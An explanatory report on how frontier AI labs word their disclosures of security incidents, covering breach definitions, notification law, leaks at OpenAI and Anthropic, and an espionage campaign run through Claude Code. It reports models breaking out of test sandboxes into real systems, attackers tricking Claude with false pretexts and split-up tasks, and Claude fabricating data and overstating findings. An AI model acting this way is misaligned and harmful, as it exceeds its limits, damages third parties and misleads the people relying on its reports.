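# How frontier AI labs disclose security incidents, and how the wording shapes public understanding

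## What a security incident is and who has to be told

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Like other companies, they have security incidents, such as an intruder getting into an account or an employee publishing a file by mistake. Each time, the lab has to decide whom to tell, how soon and in what words. For years this was mostly a matter for security staff and lawyers, but it became a public question in July 2026, when labs began to announce that their own models had broken into other organizations' computers. On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers, reported an intrusion by an autonomous AI system in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It did not yet know which model had powered the system. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done so. On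 July 30, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had got into the systems of three organizations during tests. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was the second major lab to make such an announcement that month.

All of these accounts use a few terms from AI testing. An agent is a model with tools, such as a command line or a browser, that can take many steps towards a task without anyone approving each one. Labs measure how well agents can hack inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model away from other systems and the internet. OpenAI turns off certain safeguards for these tests to measure the model's full abilities. One common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the Claude models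 were given such an exercise, with instructions that described a simulated environment without internet access. When a run goes wrong, investigators read the transcript, including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it acts and may not match what drives its behavior. They do this partly to look for misalignment, a tendency of the model to act against what its developers intend. Misalignment is different from a hole in the sandbox, which is a fault in the model's surroundings, but a run can involve both.

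### Causes, states and results

The remaining terms are general computer security terms that predate AI agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the federal government's security guidance, collects definitions from its own publications and a few others in its *Glossary*. It warns readers not to take them as "official" or "preferred" unless they come directly from law. Readers need this warning because several entries list six or more definitions that don't quite agree.

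"Event" is the broadest term. NIST's entry for *event* covers any observable occurrence in a system, so every login and software update is one. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines an adverse event as an event with a negative consequence from any cause, including a power failure. Only some adverse events are security incidents, and identifying them often takes further analysis.

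Nelson and colleagues take their definition of "incident" from a 2014 US federal statute, which covers any event that, without legal authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or computer systems, whether "actually or imminently". (Confidentiality means that only the right people can read the data, integrity that nobody has tampered with it, and availability that it is there when needed.) A violation of law or of the organization's security rules, or an imminent threat of one, also counts. Some definitions in NIST's *security incident* entry are looser, with "potentially" in place of "imminently". An incident therefore doesn't require an attacker or a loss. The term covers both an employee installing forbidden software and a gang stealing a customer database, so a company that announces "a security incident" has said very little about what happened.

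A vulnerability is a weakness that someone may "intentionally exploit or accidentally trigger", according to NIST's *vulnerability* entry. A misconfiguration is a wrong setting that "may lead to vulnerabilities", according to NIST's *misconfiguration* entry. Sources differ on whether a misconfiguration is itself a vulnerability. NIST generally counts both software flaws and bad settings as vulnerabilities, though one of its testing programs uses the word only for software flaws. *Vulnerability*, by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of flaws, lists configuration decisions among the causes of vulnerabilities. In either usage, both words describe a condition that may exist long before anyone takes advantage of it, and may never matter. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study of real cases, looked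 at weak passwords and wrong permissions in outside suppliers' cloud accounts and found that fixing half of them took almost eight months.

"Compromise" has the least settled meaning of these words. NIST's *compromise* entry has nine definitions. One is a judgment, on the balance of evidence, that a disclosure or a policy violation has taken place; several concern the misuse of secret keys; one is a verb meaning to reduce the trust that a key or device deserves. In day-to-day incident work, people mostly mean that an unauthorized party has got into a system, account or credential, or controls it. A compromise in this sense can continue after the original weakness has been repaired. In its July statement, Hugging Face listed closing the paths the intruder had used to get in separately from removing the intruder's foothold, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials.

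Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if it results in "confirmed disclosure—not just potential exposure" of data to an unauthorized party. Of the more than 31,000 incidents in its 2026 dataset, more than 22,000 met that standard, but the share varied by industry. It was about a third in finance (1,300 of 3,809) and 96% in healthcare (1,438 of 1,492). Verizon cautions that reporting rules and outside scrutiny differ between industries, so these figures partly reflect what each industry has to disclose.

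US federal agencies follow a different definition, set out in the White House Office of Management and Budget's *Preparing for and Responding to a Breach of Personally Identifiable Information* (2017). It defines a breach to include cases where an unauthorized person only "potentially accesses" personal information. Losing a laptop that holds such information is a breach, as is emailing it to the wrong address or discussing a job applicant where an outsider overhears. This definition requires less proof than Verizon's but covers a much narrower range of information. NIST's *Privacy Breach* entry borrows the federal text but removes that limit by replacing personal information with "data". The international storage-security standard ISO/IEC 27040, in an extract reprinted by the industry association SNIA, includes the accidental destruction or loss of any protected data, whether or not an outsider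 sees it.

If a thief copies a lab's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, that is a breach under Verizon's definition but not under the federal one. Most news reports use "breach" in its ordinary sense, which is that someone actually gained unauthorized access to protected data or systems. This is close to Verizon's definition but covers systems as well as data.

Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, put "breached" in the headline and "a misconfigured test" in the line below it. Both are right, because the misconfiguration was the cause and the access was the result. A reader who saw only one of the two lines would get a rather different idea of the event than one who saw both.

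### One open database

An invented case makes this easier to follow. A mid-sized software company keeps customers' names, email addresses and support messages in a cloud database.

| Date | What happens | Words that fit |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | An engineer puts the database online and forgets to set a password, which company rules require. | Misconfiguration; vulnerability; incident, because it violates a security rule |
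| March 9 | A stranger finds the database and copies 2,000 records. | Breach |
| March 11 | In one support message the stranger finds an employee's password, and uses it to log in to the company's file store. | Compromise of the employee's account |
| March 18 | A colleague notices the missing password and sets one. | The misconfiguration is over; the compromise goes on |
| March 22 | The security team reads the logs, sees the copying and the logins, and resets the employee's password. | The compromise is over; the company can now confirm the breach |

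Between March 18 and March 22, the company knows that the records were exposed but not whether anyone took them. A federal agency in that position would already call this a breach, while Verizon's analysts would still call it an incident. The Office of Management and Budget expects that an occurrence will often start as an incident and become a breach once someone works out what information it involved.

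Suppose the company writes to its customers on March 23. "We identified and corrected a misconfiguration" would be accurate, but it wouldn't tell customers that someone had copied records. "An attacker breached our database" would also be accurate, but it would leave out that the database had no password. "A security incident affected one of our systems" would be too vague for anyone to dispute. All three sentences are true, so checking a disclosure for false statements reveals little. A fuller version would need only a line or two more to say that the company left the database without a password for 17 days, that a stranger copied 2,000 records, and that the same stranger had access to an employee's account until March 22.

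Verizon's analysts record who was behind an event (the actor) separately from what was done (the action). "Error" is one of their seven kinds of action, alongside hacking and malware. An employee who leaves papers on a plane counts as an actor, just as a criminal does. The analysts would record the open database as both an employee's error and an outsider's intrusion.

### Whom the law obliges a company to tell

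Several groups may have a claim to be told about a security incident. The people and organizations whose data or systems were affected have the most practical claim, because they can change passwords and check their own systems for intruders. Regulators want to check whether the company met its duties. Investors want to know what the incident will cost. Members of the public, including other companies that run the same software, have an obvious interest in knowing, but general law gives them almost no right to be told. Most duties to disclose come from three sets of rules, each with its own trigger.

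The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration, or unauthorized disclosure of, or access to, information about an identifiable person. Article 33, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, requires the organization to notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless a risk to people's rights and freedoms is unlikely. A late notice must give reasons for the delay, and an organization that does not have all the facts may supply them in stages. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, a lawyer's guide, explains that the organization must also inform the people affected when the risk to them is high.

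The filing deadline depends on when the company became "aware" of the breach. European regulators take this to mean reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, and they allow a short investigation first. In the invented case, a cautious lawyer would count from March 18, when the colleague found the database open, and file by March 21. A bolder one would argue for March 22, when the logs confirmed that personal data had been compromised, and file by March 25.

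Every US state has its own breach notification law, and which ones apply depends on where the affected people live. These laws typically require notice when someone acquires, without authorization, a person's name together with sensitive data such as a Social Security number, driver's license number or bank account details. Most exempt encrypted data. Some set a deadline in days, while others require notice without unreasonable delay. Many also require a report to the state's attorney general when enough residents are affected. The law firm Hunton pointed out that the federal definition, which includes "potential" access, is broader than many state laws. In the example, where the stranger copied the names and email addresses of 2,000 customers, many states would not require notifying the customers unless the support messages contained something more sensitive.

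To keep investors informed, a rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 requires companies that file reports with it to disclose a cybersecurity incident publicly within four business days of determining that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A company may make that determination weeks after discovering the incident, but it may not delay unreasonably. The rule concerns incidents that endanger the company's own systems and information. It is not clear that it would apply if a listed company's software damaged someone else's server but left the company's own systems unharmed, even if the resulting lawsuits were expensive.

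If the database held test questions, source code and research notes instead of customer records, and the company were privately owned, a stranger could copy everything without triggering any of the three disclosure rules. The GDPR and the state laws would not require a notice because no personal data are involved, and the SEC's rule would not apply because the company does not file with the SEC. Security professionals would still call it a serious breach. Much of what a frontier lab most wants to protect is of this kind, including model weights, training code and unpublished results. Contracts may fill some of the gap. The Office of Management and Budget, for example, requires federal agencies to include in their contracts a duty to report even a suspected breach of personal information. Hospitals, banks and operators of critical infrastructure have their own rules, and California and the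 European Union have added reporting duties specifically for AI developers.

When a lab's model is the intruder, the legal duty to notify usually falls on the victim. The GDPR places it on the organization that decides why and how to use the data, and the state laws similarly place it on whoever owns or holds the data. But the victim may not have noticed the intrusion, in which case it can't notify anyone until the lab gets in touch. Anthropic began reviewing its old test runs on July 23, 2026, and had identified all three intrusions by the next day. It tried to notify the three organizations on July 27 but was able to reach only two of them.

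### What the profession expects

Security professionals have customs that go beyond the law in some respects, and they developed them mainly for other purposes than informing the public.

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the best-established disclosure practice. Someone who finds a flaw in a product reports it privately to the vendor, the vendor prepares a fix, and the details come out only when users can protect themselves. A coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center may step in when the vendor is slow to answer or the flaw affects many products at once. Finders usually set a deadline, because a vendor could otherwise stay silent indefinitely. The CERT Coordination Center ordinarily allows 45 days from the first report, and Google's Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to produce a fix.

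This custom also gives "disclose" a second meaning that can mislead an outsider. When OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that it had "responsibly disclosed" a flaw, it meant that it had told the software's maker. It had not published the flaw. A company can tell a vendor about a weakness, a victim about an intrusion, or the public about either, without doing the others.

Indicators of compromise are traces an intruder leaves behind, such as network addresses, file fingerprints or account names, that other organizations can search for in their own records. Hugging Face extracted indicators from a log of more than 17,000 events. A list of addresses may let a security team at another company find the same intruder within the hour, whereas a general statement that "a sophisticated actor" got in gives the team nothing to look for. Users need simpler information, and Hugging Face advised them to replace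 their access tokens (strings that work like passwords for software) and review recent activity on their accounts.

Companies sometimes give such advice before they are sure what happened. In an earlier incident, Hugging Face had only "suspicions" that someone had accessed some of the secrets stored with applications on its platform. The company revoked tokens and informed the affected users, law enforcement and data protection authorities, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*. Hugging Face did not say how many people might be affected.

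The blameless post-mortem comes from large online services and, before that, from aviation and medicine. After a failure, the people involved write down what happened, in order, with causes and remedies, and nobody is punished for what the document contains. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, explained in 2012 that engineers who fear blame will hold back details their colleagues need to prevent a repeat. The writers therefore assume that everyone acted sensibly on what they knew at the time, and ask why the system made the mistake easy. They might write "The tool accepted a database without a password" instead of naming the engineer. Nelson and colleagues make a related case for root cause analysis, and add that organizations should often share lessons as soon as they have them, since recovery from a modern incident can take weeks or months.

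Describing an incident in terms of tools and settings rather than people works well inside a company, where it protects individual employees from their employer. It doesn't excuse the employer from responsibility to the people it harmed. When the same style is used for customers, a post-mortem that says a tool accepted a command or a setting allowed access can leave out both the engineer and the company. Some rules try to encourage disclosure without removing the company's responsibility. Under the federal contract terms, a report of a breach is not by itself evidence that the contractor failed to protect the data, though the contractor may still be found at fault on other evidence.

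### Good reasons to wait

A company that has just discovered an intrusion often has sound reasons to say less than it knows. If the weakness is in a product that thousands of others use, and no fix exists yet, a full description would show other attackers how to exploit it. If the intruder is still in the network, an announcement may prompt them to destroy evidence or move to a part that nobody is watching. Police sometimes ask the company to delay disclosure. The SEC's rule allows a delay when the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and it does not require technical detail that would hinder the response. Victims may also prefer not to be named.

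A company may also know little about an incident at first. Early findings are often wrong, and a company that announces a number on the second day may have to triple it on the tenth. Companies usually publish what they know and say what is still unclear. Hugging Face did so on July 16, when it wrote that it was still assessing whether customer data were affected.

But waiting can do harm, usually to other people. The Office of Management and Budget tells federal staff to report a suspected breach internally before anyone has confirmed it, and gives the example of a lost phone. If staff report the loss at once, the agency may be able to wipe the phone remotely. If they wait a few days, a stranger may have read what is on it. The same reasoning applies to a customer whose stolen password still works.

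A reason to withhold one fact about an incident may not apply to others. An unpatched flaw justifies withholding the product's name and the attack method, but it does not justify failing to tell customers that their records were taken, because telling them doesn't help an attacker. OpenAI's first statement, on July 21, described the flawed software only by its function; the company named the product in an update a week later. Outsiders have a harder time judging whether an unfinished investigation justifies silence, since only the company knows how much work remains. By the end of July, OpenAI had promised a technical report "in the coming weeks", and Fortune (2026) described significant pressure on it from security researchers and executives to give its side of the story.

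Companies also stay quiet because they fear embarrassment and lawsuits, though they are unlikely to say so in their statements. Verizon receives anonymized data from almost a hundred contributors, but it still complains of a "culture of secrecy" around incidents and often lacks specific details about a case.

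## Intrusions and leaks at the labs: OpenAI in 2023 and 2025, Anthropic in 2026

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about the design of the company's AI technology. OpenAI told its employees that April. The public found out on July 4, 2024, when the New York Times published an account from two people familiar with the incident. The article ran in Malaysia the next day as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (The Star, 2024). In this case, and in the later leaks at OpenAI's supplier and at Anthropic, outsiders obtained information that belonged to a lab or its users, without any action by a model. Each time, the lab had to decide what to call the incident.

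### A theft that OpenAI kept inside the company

The hacker copied the details from an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's newest technology, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Executives told staff about the incident at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco. They also informed the board of directors, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's later version of the Times article, *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

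The two sources also said the executives did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The sources said the executives did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency because they thought the hacker was acting alone, with "no known ties" to another country's government, and so saw no threat to national security.

OpenAI's reason for not telling the public follows the law fairly closely, since breach notification rules mostly protect personal data, not a private company's research. It also fits how OpenAI handled a ChatGPT bug that showed some users other people's data in March 2023. OpenAI published nothing when the data were its own, but it published a long explanation of the bug within the week. The company estimated that the bug might have revealed payment-related information of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during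 a nine-hour window. It listed what a stranger could have seen, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of credit cards, traced the fault to a software library, and apologized.

The reason for not calling the FBI is weaker. "No known ties" means only that OpenAI hadn't found any, and the FBI can look for them in ways a private company can't. A lone hacker can also sell what he steals. In the executives' favor, the stolen details may not have been very dangerous. The Times found little evidence in 2024 that AI systems of the time were a significant national security risk, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the paper that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not greatly harm society. But that is mainly a reason to stay calm about the theft, and OpenAI could have called the FBI confidentially without alarming anyone.

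After the story broke, an OpenAI spokesperson told TechRepublic that the company had "identified and fixed the underlying issue" (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*). Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* gave the wording as "underlying security issue". In both versions, "issue" refers to the weakness that let the hacker in. Someone who read only this statement would suppose that engineers had found and repaired a bug. They would not learn that the hacker had stolen information, which the repair could not recover. The newspaper headline could overstate the theft, because "OpenAI secrets" might suggest that the hacker had taken the models themselves.

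### Aschenbrenner's memo and a problem with the dates

Some employees took the incident as a sign that China or another foreign adversary could steal OpenAI's technology, and asked how seriously the company was treating security. The best known, Leopold Aschenbrenner, worked on methods for controlling future AI systems. According to the Times, he sent the board a memo after the breach, arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

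Aschenbrenner had given his own account a month earlier, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" and shared it with colleagues and a few leaders, most of whom found it helpful. A few weeks later, "a major security incident" prompted him to send the memo to some board members, and human resources then gave him a formal warning. He said that when OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

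OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised "did not lead to his separation". Aschenbrenner says that the company told employees he had leaked information, and that the leak was a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment.

In a longer version of the spokesperson's reply, quoted by TheBlaze, OpenAI said it had dealt with the incident and informed the board before Aschenbrenner joined the company, which does not fit the usual account. He joined as part of a new research team that OpenAI announced in July 2023, three months after the all-hands meeting. The incident he described happened a few weeks after he wrote a memo as an employee, so it can hardly be the intrusion of early 2023, although the Times treated the two as the same event. According to a footnote to Patel's transcript, an item once linked where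 he describes the incident was not the one he meant.

The more natural reading is that there were two incidents and that the later one has never been publicly described, though someone may have the dates wrong. If there were two, OpenAI's answer that the board already knew was about a different event. Outsiders have no good way to settle this, because OpenAI published no dated notice of either incident.

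Five senators cited the Times article in a July 22, 2024 letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024), fifteen months after the company's staff learned of the theft. They asked what OpenAI did to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its models and research, and whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity.

### Mixpanel and the question of whose systems

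OpenAI acted much faster in November 2025, when an attacker stole information about its users. The attacker got into Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI paid to track how people used the website for its API (the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models), and exported a dataset that included this information.

OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) reports that Mixpanel became aware of the attacker on November 9 and gave OpenAI the affected dataset on November 25. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025) dates the discovery to November 8 and traces the intrusion to a fraudulent text message. OpenAI notified the public quickly, one day after receiving the dataset, but it did not say when Mixpanel first warned it of an investigation, so outsiders cannot tell how long OpenAI knew that something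 was wrong.

The notice was useful to the people it concerned. OpenAI said the dataset might contain names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser and operating system details, referring websites, and account identification numbers. It also listed what the attacker had not obtained, including chats, passwords, payment details and the keys developers use to access its models. It warned that criminals could use the names and addresses to write convincing fake emails, and told users they did not need to change their passwords. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began contacting affected users directly, but did not say how many there were.

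OpenAI wrote near the top of its disclosure, "This was not a breach of OpenAI's systems." That is true, since the attacker was in Mixpanel's systems. But the people in the dataset had given their names to OpenAI, and many of them had probably never heard of Mixpanel. It mattered to them that a stranger now had their email address and knew they had an OpenAI account. OpenAI had chosen the supplier and decided what to send it, so under the GDPR, OpenAI would generally have been responsible for notifying regulators. A hurried reader could take "not a breach of OpenAI's systems" to mean that OpenAI users' data had not been breached.

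Some of the press overcorrected. SecurityBrief UK's *Data breach at OpenAI through analytics provider Mixpanel platform* (2025) put the breach "at OpenAI" in its headline, although the article explained that OpenAI's own systems were unaffected. SiliconANGLE's headline accurately named both the company the attacker entered and the company whose users' data the attacker took, without being any longer.

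The original notice also contained a mistake. It said that "Users of ChatGPT and other products were not impacted", a sentence preserved in OODA Loop's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident*. On December 19, OpenAI revised the notice to say that the incident had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, namely those who had submitted help requests or logged in to the developer site. OpenAI called the change a "clarification" and described it as an addition, without mentioning that the new sentence had replaced the earlier denial.

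OpenAI said it had notified every affected person as part of its original outreach. If so, it told some ChatGPT users privately that the incident affected them while its public notice said it affected none. The practical harm was probably small because those users had their own warning. But the public notice was wrong for 23 days, and the December 19 revision would ordinarily be called a correction.

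### Two exposures at Anthropic in one week

In March 2026, outsiders twice found Anthropic's internal material on the open internet without breaking in. The first discovery involved the software Anthropic uses to publish its website. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, for Fortune, that close to 3,000 unpublished files were available without a login to anyone who knew how to request them. The software made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and apparently nobody had marked these.

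The companion article *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, had each located the files. Fortune told Anthropic about the files on Thursday, March 26. Anthropic closed off access the same day, and Fortune published that night.

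Most of the files were discarded images and logos, but they also included a draft announcement of an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, which Anthropic described as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic worried in the draft that hackers would soon use such models faster than defenders could respond. The store also held a plan for a private retreat for European chief executives and an image whose title referred to an employee's parental leave.

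Anthropic's spokesperson first spoke of "an issue with one of our external CMS tools" (content management system, the website software). On its own, this suggests that a supplier's product had failed. The spokesperson also attributed the exposure to "human error in the CMS configuration". This is closer to the researchers' finding that the software had worked as designed and someone at Anthropic had left the default setting in place. Computer security specialists call this a misconfiguration.

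The spokesperson called the material "early drafts of content considered for publication". That may fairly describe most of the 3,000 files, but the Mythos announcement already had headings and a publication date, and looked to Nolan like part of a planned launch. A reader who went by "early drafts" would guess that the leak was unimportant, when it had revealed a model that Anthropic considered a serious cybersecurity risk. The statements in Fortune did not cover how long the files had been open or whether anyone else had downloaded them.

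Five days later, on March 31, Anthropic released a new version of Claude Code, its programming agent, through npm, a public service for downloading software. The package included a debugging file that gave access to the program's original source code, about 512,000 lines. Chaofan Shou, an intern at another company, announced the discovery on X by 4:23 a.m. New York time, and within hours developers had copied the code across the internet, according to VentureBeat (2026).

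Anthropic confirmed the leak that day. It told reporters that a release had "included some internal source code" but no sensitive customer data or credentials, and called the event "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". The word "some" is accurate relative to all the code Anthropic owns, but Anthropic appears to have uploaded all of the code for Claude Code, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*. The code also contained figures that a lab would not normally share with its competitors. VentureBeat found notes on an unreleased model, including that a recent version made false claims 29 to 30% of the time, up from 16.7% in an earlier one.

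The leak exposed the software around the model, which gives it instructions and lets it use tools. It did not include model weights, so nobody could use it to rebuild Claude. On April 2, Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude was critical to national security operations and that the country would lose its advantage if someone replicated it. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) printed his warning alongside Anthropic's phrase "not a security breach". Gottheimer's fear went well beyond what the leaked code made possible, and Anthropic could have helped him see why by saying that the model itself had not leaked, which its phrase did not make clear.

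### Whether a leak can be "not a security breach"

Anthropic had used similar words before. In January 2024, a contractor sent a file with some customers' names and account balances to the wrong recipient. Anthropic notified the customers and described the mistake to VentureBeat as a one-off "caused by human error — not a breach of Anthropic systems". Like OpenAI in the Mixpanel notice, Anthropic denied only that someone had breached its own systems, and both denials were true. By March 2026, Anthropic had dropped the reference to systems and made the much broader claim that there had been no security breach at all.

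Whether the larger claim is true depends on the definition of "breach". Verizon's definition requires confirmed disclosure of data, and the US federal definition covers personal information. In everyday speech, people tend to picture someone breaking in.

| Incident | Did outsiders actually get the data? | Did it include personal information? | Did anyone break in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal forum, 2023 | Yes | None reported | Yes |
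| Anthropic's misdirected file, 2024 | Yes | Probably, where a customer was an individual | No |
| Mixpanel, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, at Mixpanel |
| Anthropic's website files, 2026 | Yes | Possibly, in the parental leave image | No |
| Claude Code's source code, 2026 | Yes | None reported | No |

The Claude Code leak meets Verizon's definition because Anthropic plainly did not consider the people who downloaded the source code entitled to it. By the morning after the leak, Anthropic had used a copyright takedown request to remove more than 8,000 copies and adaptations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Claude Code Leak Did Not Expose Customer Data*. Verizon also counts mistakes among the causes of breaches, so a breach does not require an intruder. The argument against counting the leak is that Anthropic had placed the package on a public site for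 anyone to download, so the people who downloaded it had permission and there was no protection to fail.

Anthropic was right that the source code leak was not a breach under the federal definition, since the reports mention no personal information in the code. It was also right in the everyday sense of the word. Many customers who hear "security breach" will assume that a criminal has their data, and Anthropic had good reason to tell them otherwise. But it could have said that nobody had broken in and that customers' data were safe without rejecting the word "breach", which many security professionals would have used for the leak.

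A narrow denial is helpful when the speaker also says what did happen. Later in 2026, members of Congress discussed reports that unauthorized users had reached Mythos through a vendor's systems. "While not model-weight theft", they wrote in a letter from the Office of Representative Latta, the incident showed that restricted models quickly become targets. Readers learned that people had reportedly gained access to the model but had not copied it.

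The other half of Anthropic's sentence, "human error", names a cause, as "misconfiguration" does, so it can't rule out a breach. VentureBeat's article on the 2024 case attributed 95% of data breaches to human error. Even if the true figure is far lower, a company that says "human error, not a breach" is presenting two things that very often occur together as alternatives. The phrase conveys to the public that there was no attacker, but it may also leave the impression that one employee was careless and that the problem ended when somebody noticed.

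Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, rejected that picture on the company's behalf. "It's never an individual's fault", he wrote on X, and he blamed a manual step in the release process that Anthropic should have automated better, as quoted in ITPro's *‘There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated’*. Engineers use this blameless style among themselves, and here the public learned more from it than from the official statement. Cherny identified something the company could fix and said that his team had already made some of the changes.

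His explanation also fits the history better. Anthropic had accidentally exposed Claude Code's source code once before, in February 2025, and withdrew that version. Paz, the LayerX researcher, thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards in 2026, but Anthropic told Fortune that nobody had bypassed them. If that is correct, the company's normal checks failed to stop the second leak, a year after the first.

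## Attackers using a model: Anthropic's espionage report of November 2025

In September 2025, hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about thirty organizations around the world. The targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got into a few of them and copied data. Anthropic disclosed the attacks on November 13 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a blog post that linked to a 13-page report of the same name. Anthropic judged "with high confidence" that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

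Anthropic reported that people had used its product to break into other organizations. Anthropic itself had not been breached. Security companies call this kind of disclosure a threat intelligence report. Any legal duty to notify fell mainly on the victims, so Anthropic largely chose whether to publish, when, and in how much detail. Its incentives also differed from those of a company disclosing its own leak. OpenAI and Anthropic have tended to play down leaks of their own material, but critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating this event.

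Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them, coordinated with the authorities and notified affected organizations "as appropriate". It published its report about seven weeks later and did not explain the delay or say when the hacking had begun. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests Claude for dangerous abilities, gave more of the timeline to two House subcommittees on December 17. He testified that Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

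Anthropic was also vague about how many intrusions succeeded, writing "a small number of cases" in its blog post and "a handful" in its full report. SC Media took "a handful" to mean 10 to 17% of the targets, which would be three to five organizations.

### Claude as orchestrator and as deceived tool

The phrase "AI-orchestrated" presents the AI as the organizer and leaves out the hackers. Anthropic strengthened this impression by calling the operation the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". But further down the same post, Anthropic makes clear that the hackers were in charge. They chose the targets, built the software framework that ran the attacks, and "manipulated" Claude into taking part.

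Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the hackers lied to it. They presented the attacks as defensive testing by a legitimate cybersecurity firm and gave Claude small tasks without revealing the overall plan. According to the blog post, they told Claude that it was an employee of the firm, but according to the full report, they claimed to be employees themselves. Readers will picture an AI running a spy operation if they remember the title, or a tool that criminals tricked if they remember the lie.

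The full report is inconsistent about Claude's role in orchestrating the attack. In one passage, the framework uses Claude "as an orchestration system" that divides the work among other copies of Claude. In the next paragraph, Claude is an "execution engine within a larger automated system", and separate logic keeps track of the attack and moves it from one phase to the next. If the second description is more accurate, software designed by people did much of the orchestration. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, tended toward that view in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said building the framework was the hardest part of the whole system and called it "human intensive".

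People also made the most important decisions during the attacks. According to Anthropic, a human operator approved the move from looking around to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to get deeper into a network, and the final choice of what data to take. The company estimated that each hacking campaign involved four to six critical decisions. Operators spent little time on these decisions, but they still chose whether to break in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and using a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

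The account of how the attackers lied to the model also affects how much blame falls on Anthropic. Graham told Congress that the company had faced a "sophisticated and well-resourced effort" to get around its safeguards. Representative Seth Magaziner objected that a request to look for vulnerabilities should immediately raise a flag. Graham called this one of the key issues with cybersecurity. Honest security testers routinely make the same request, so a model that refused it would be little use to them.

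### What the 80 to 90 percent counts

The best-known number in the disclosure is 80 to 90 percent, the share of the work that Anthropic credited to Claude. Anthropic has given several descriptions of what the percentage is a share of.

| Where the figure appears | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| Blog post | "the campaign" |
| Full report | "all tactical work" |
| Graham's written testimony | the campaign's tasks |
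| Graham's spoken testimony | work that "previously required humans" |

The four wordings describe different quantities. Choosing targets and building the framework are part of "the campaign", but hardly count as "tactical work". If the hackers spent two months building the framework and two weeks using it, Claude could have done 90% of the tactical work but a much smaller part of the whole campaign. The broadest wording is in the blog post, which Anthropic wrote for general readers.

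It is also unclear what Anthropic counted. It based the figure on the operation's pace, request volume and patterns of activity, but did not publish a unit or a calculation. The unit was probably not hours. In the full report's two worked examples, the operator's share of the time is between 1% and 14%, which only partly overlaps with the 10% to 20% that Anthropic assigned to humans. If the unit was individual actions, a high percentage is much less remarkable, because hackers have long used programs that send thousands of probes automatically. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for coming forward but made a similar point. "We still don't know which tasks were truly accelerated by AI", she wrote, as opposed to what standard tools could have done.

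Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so it probably missed some of the human work. It reported that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as a critical discovery. The hackers had to check everything Claude told them, and they may well have done much of that checking outside Claude.

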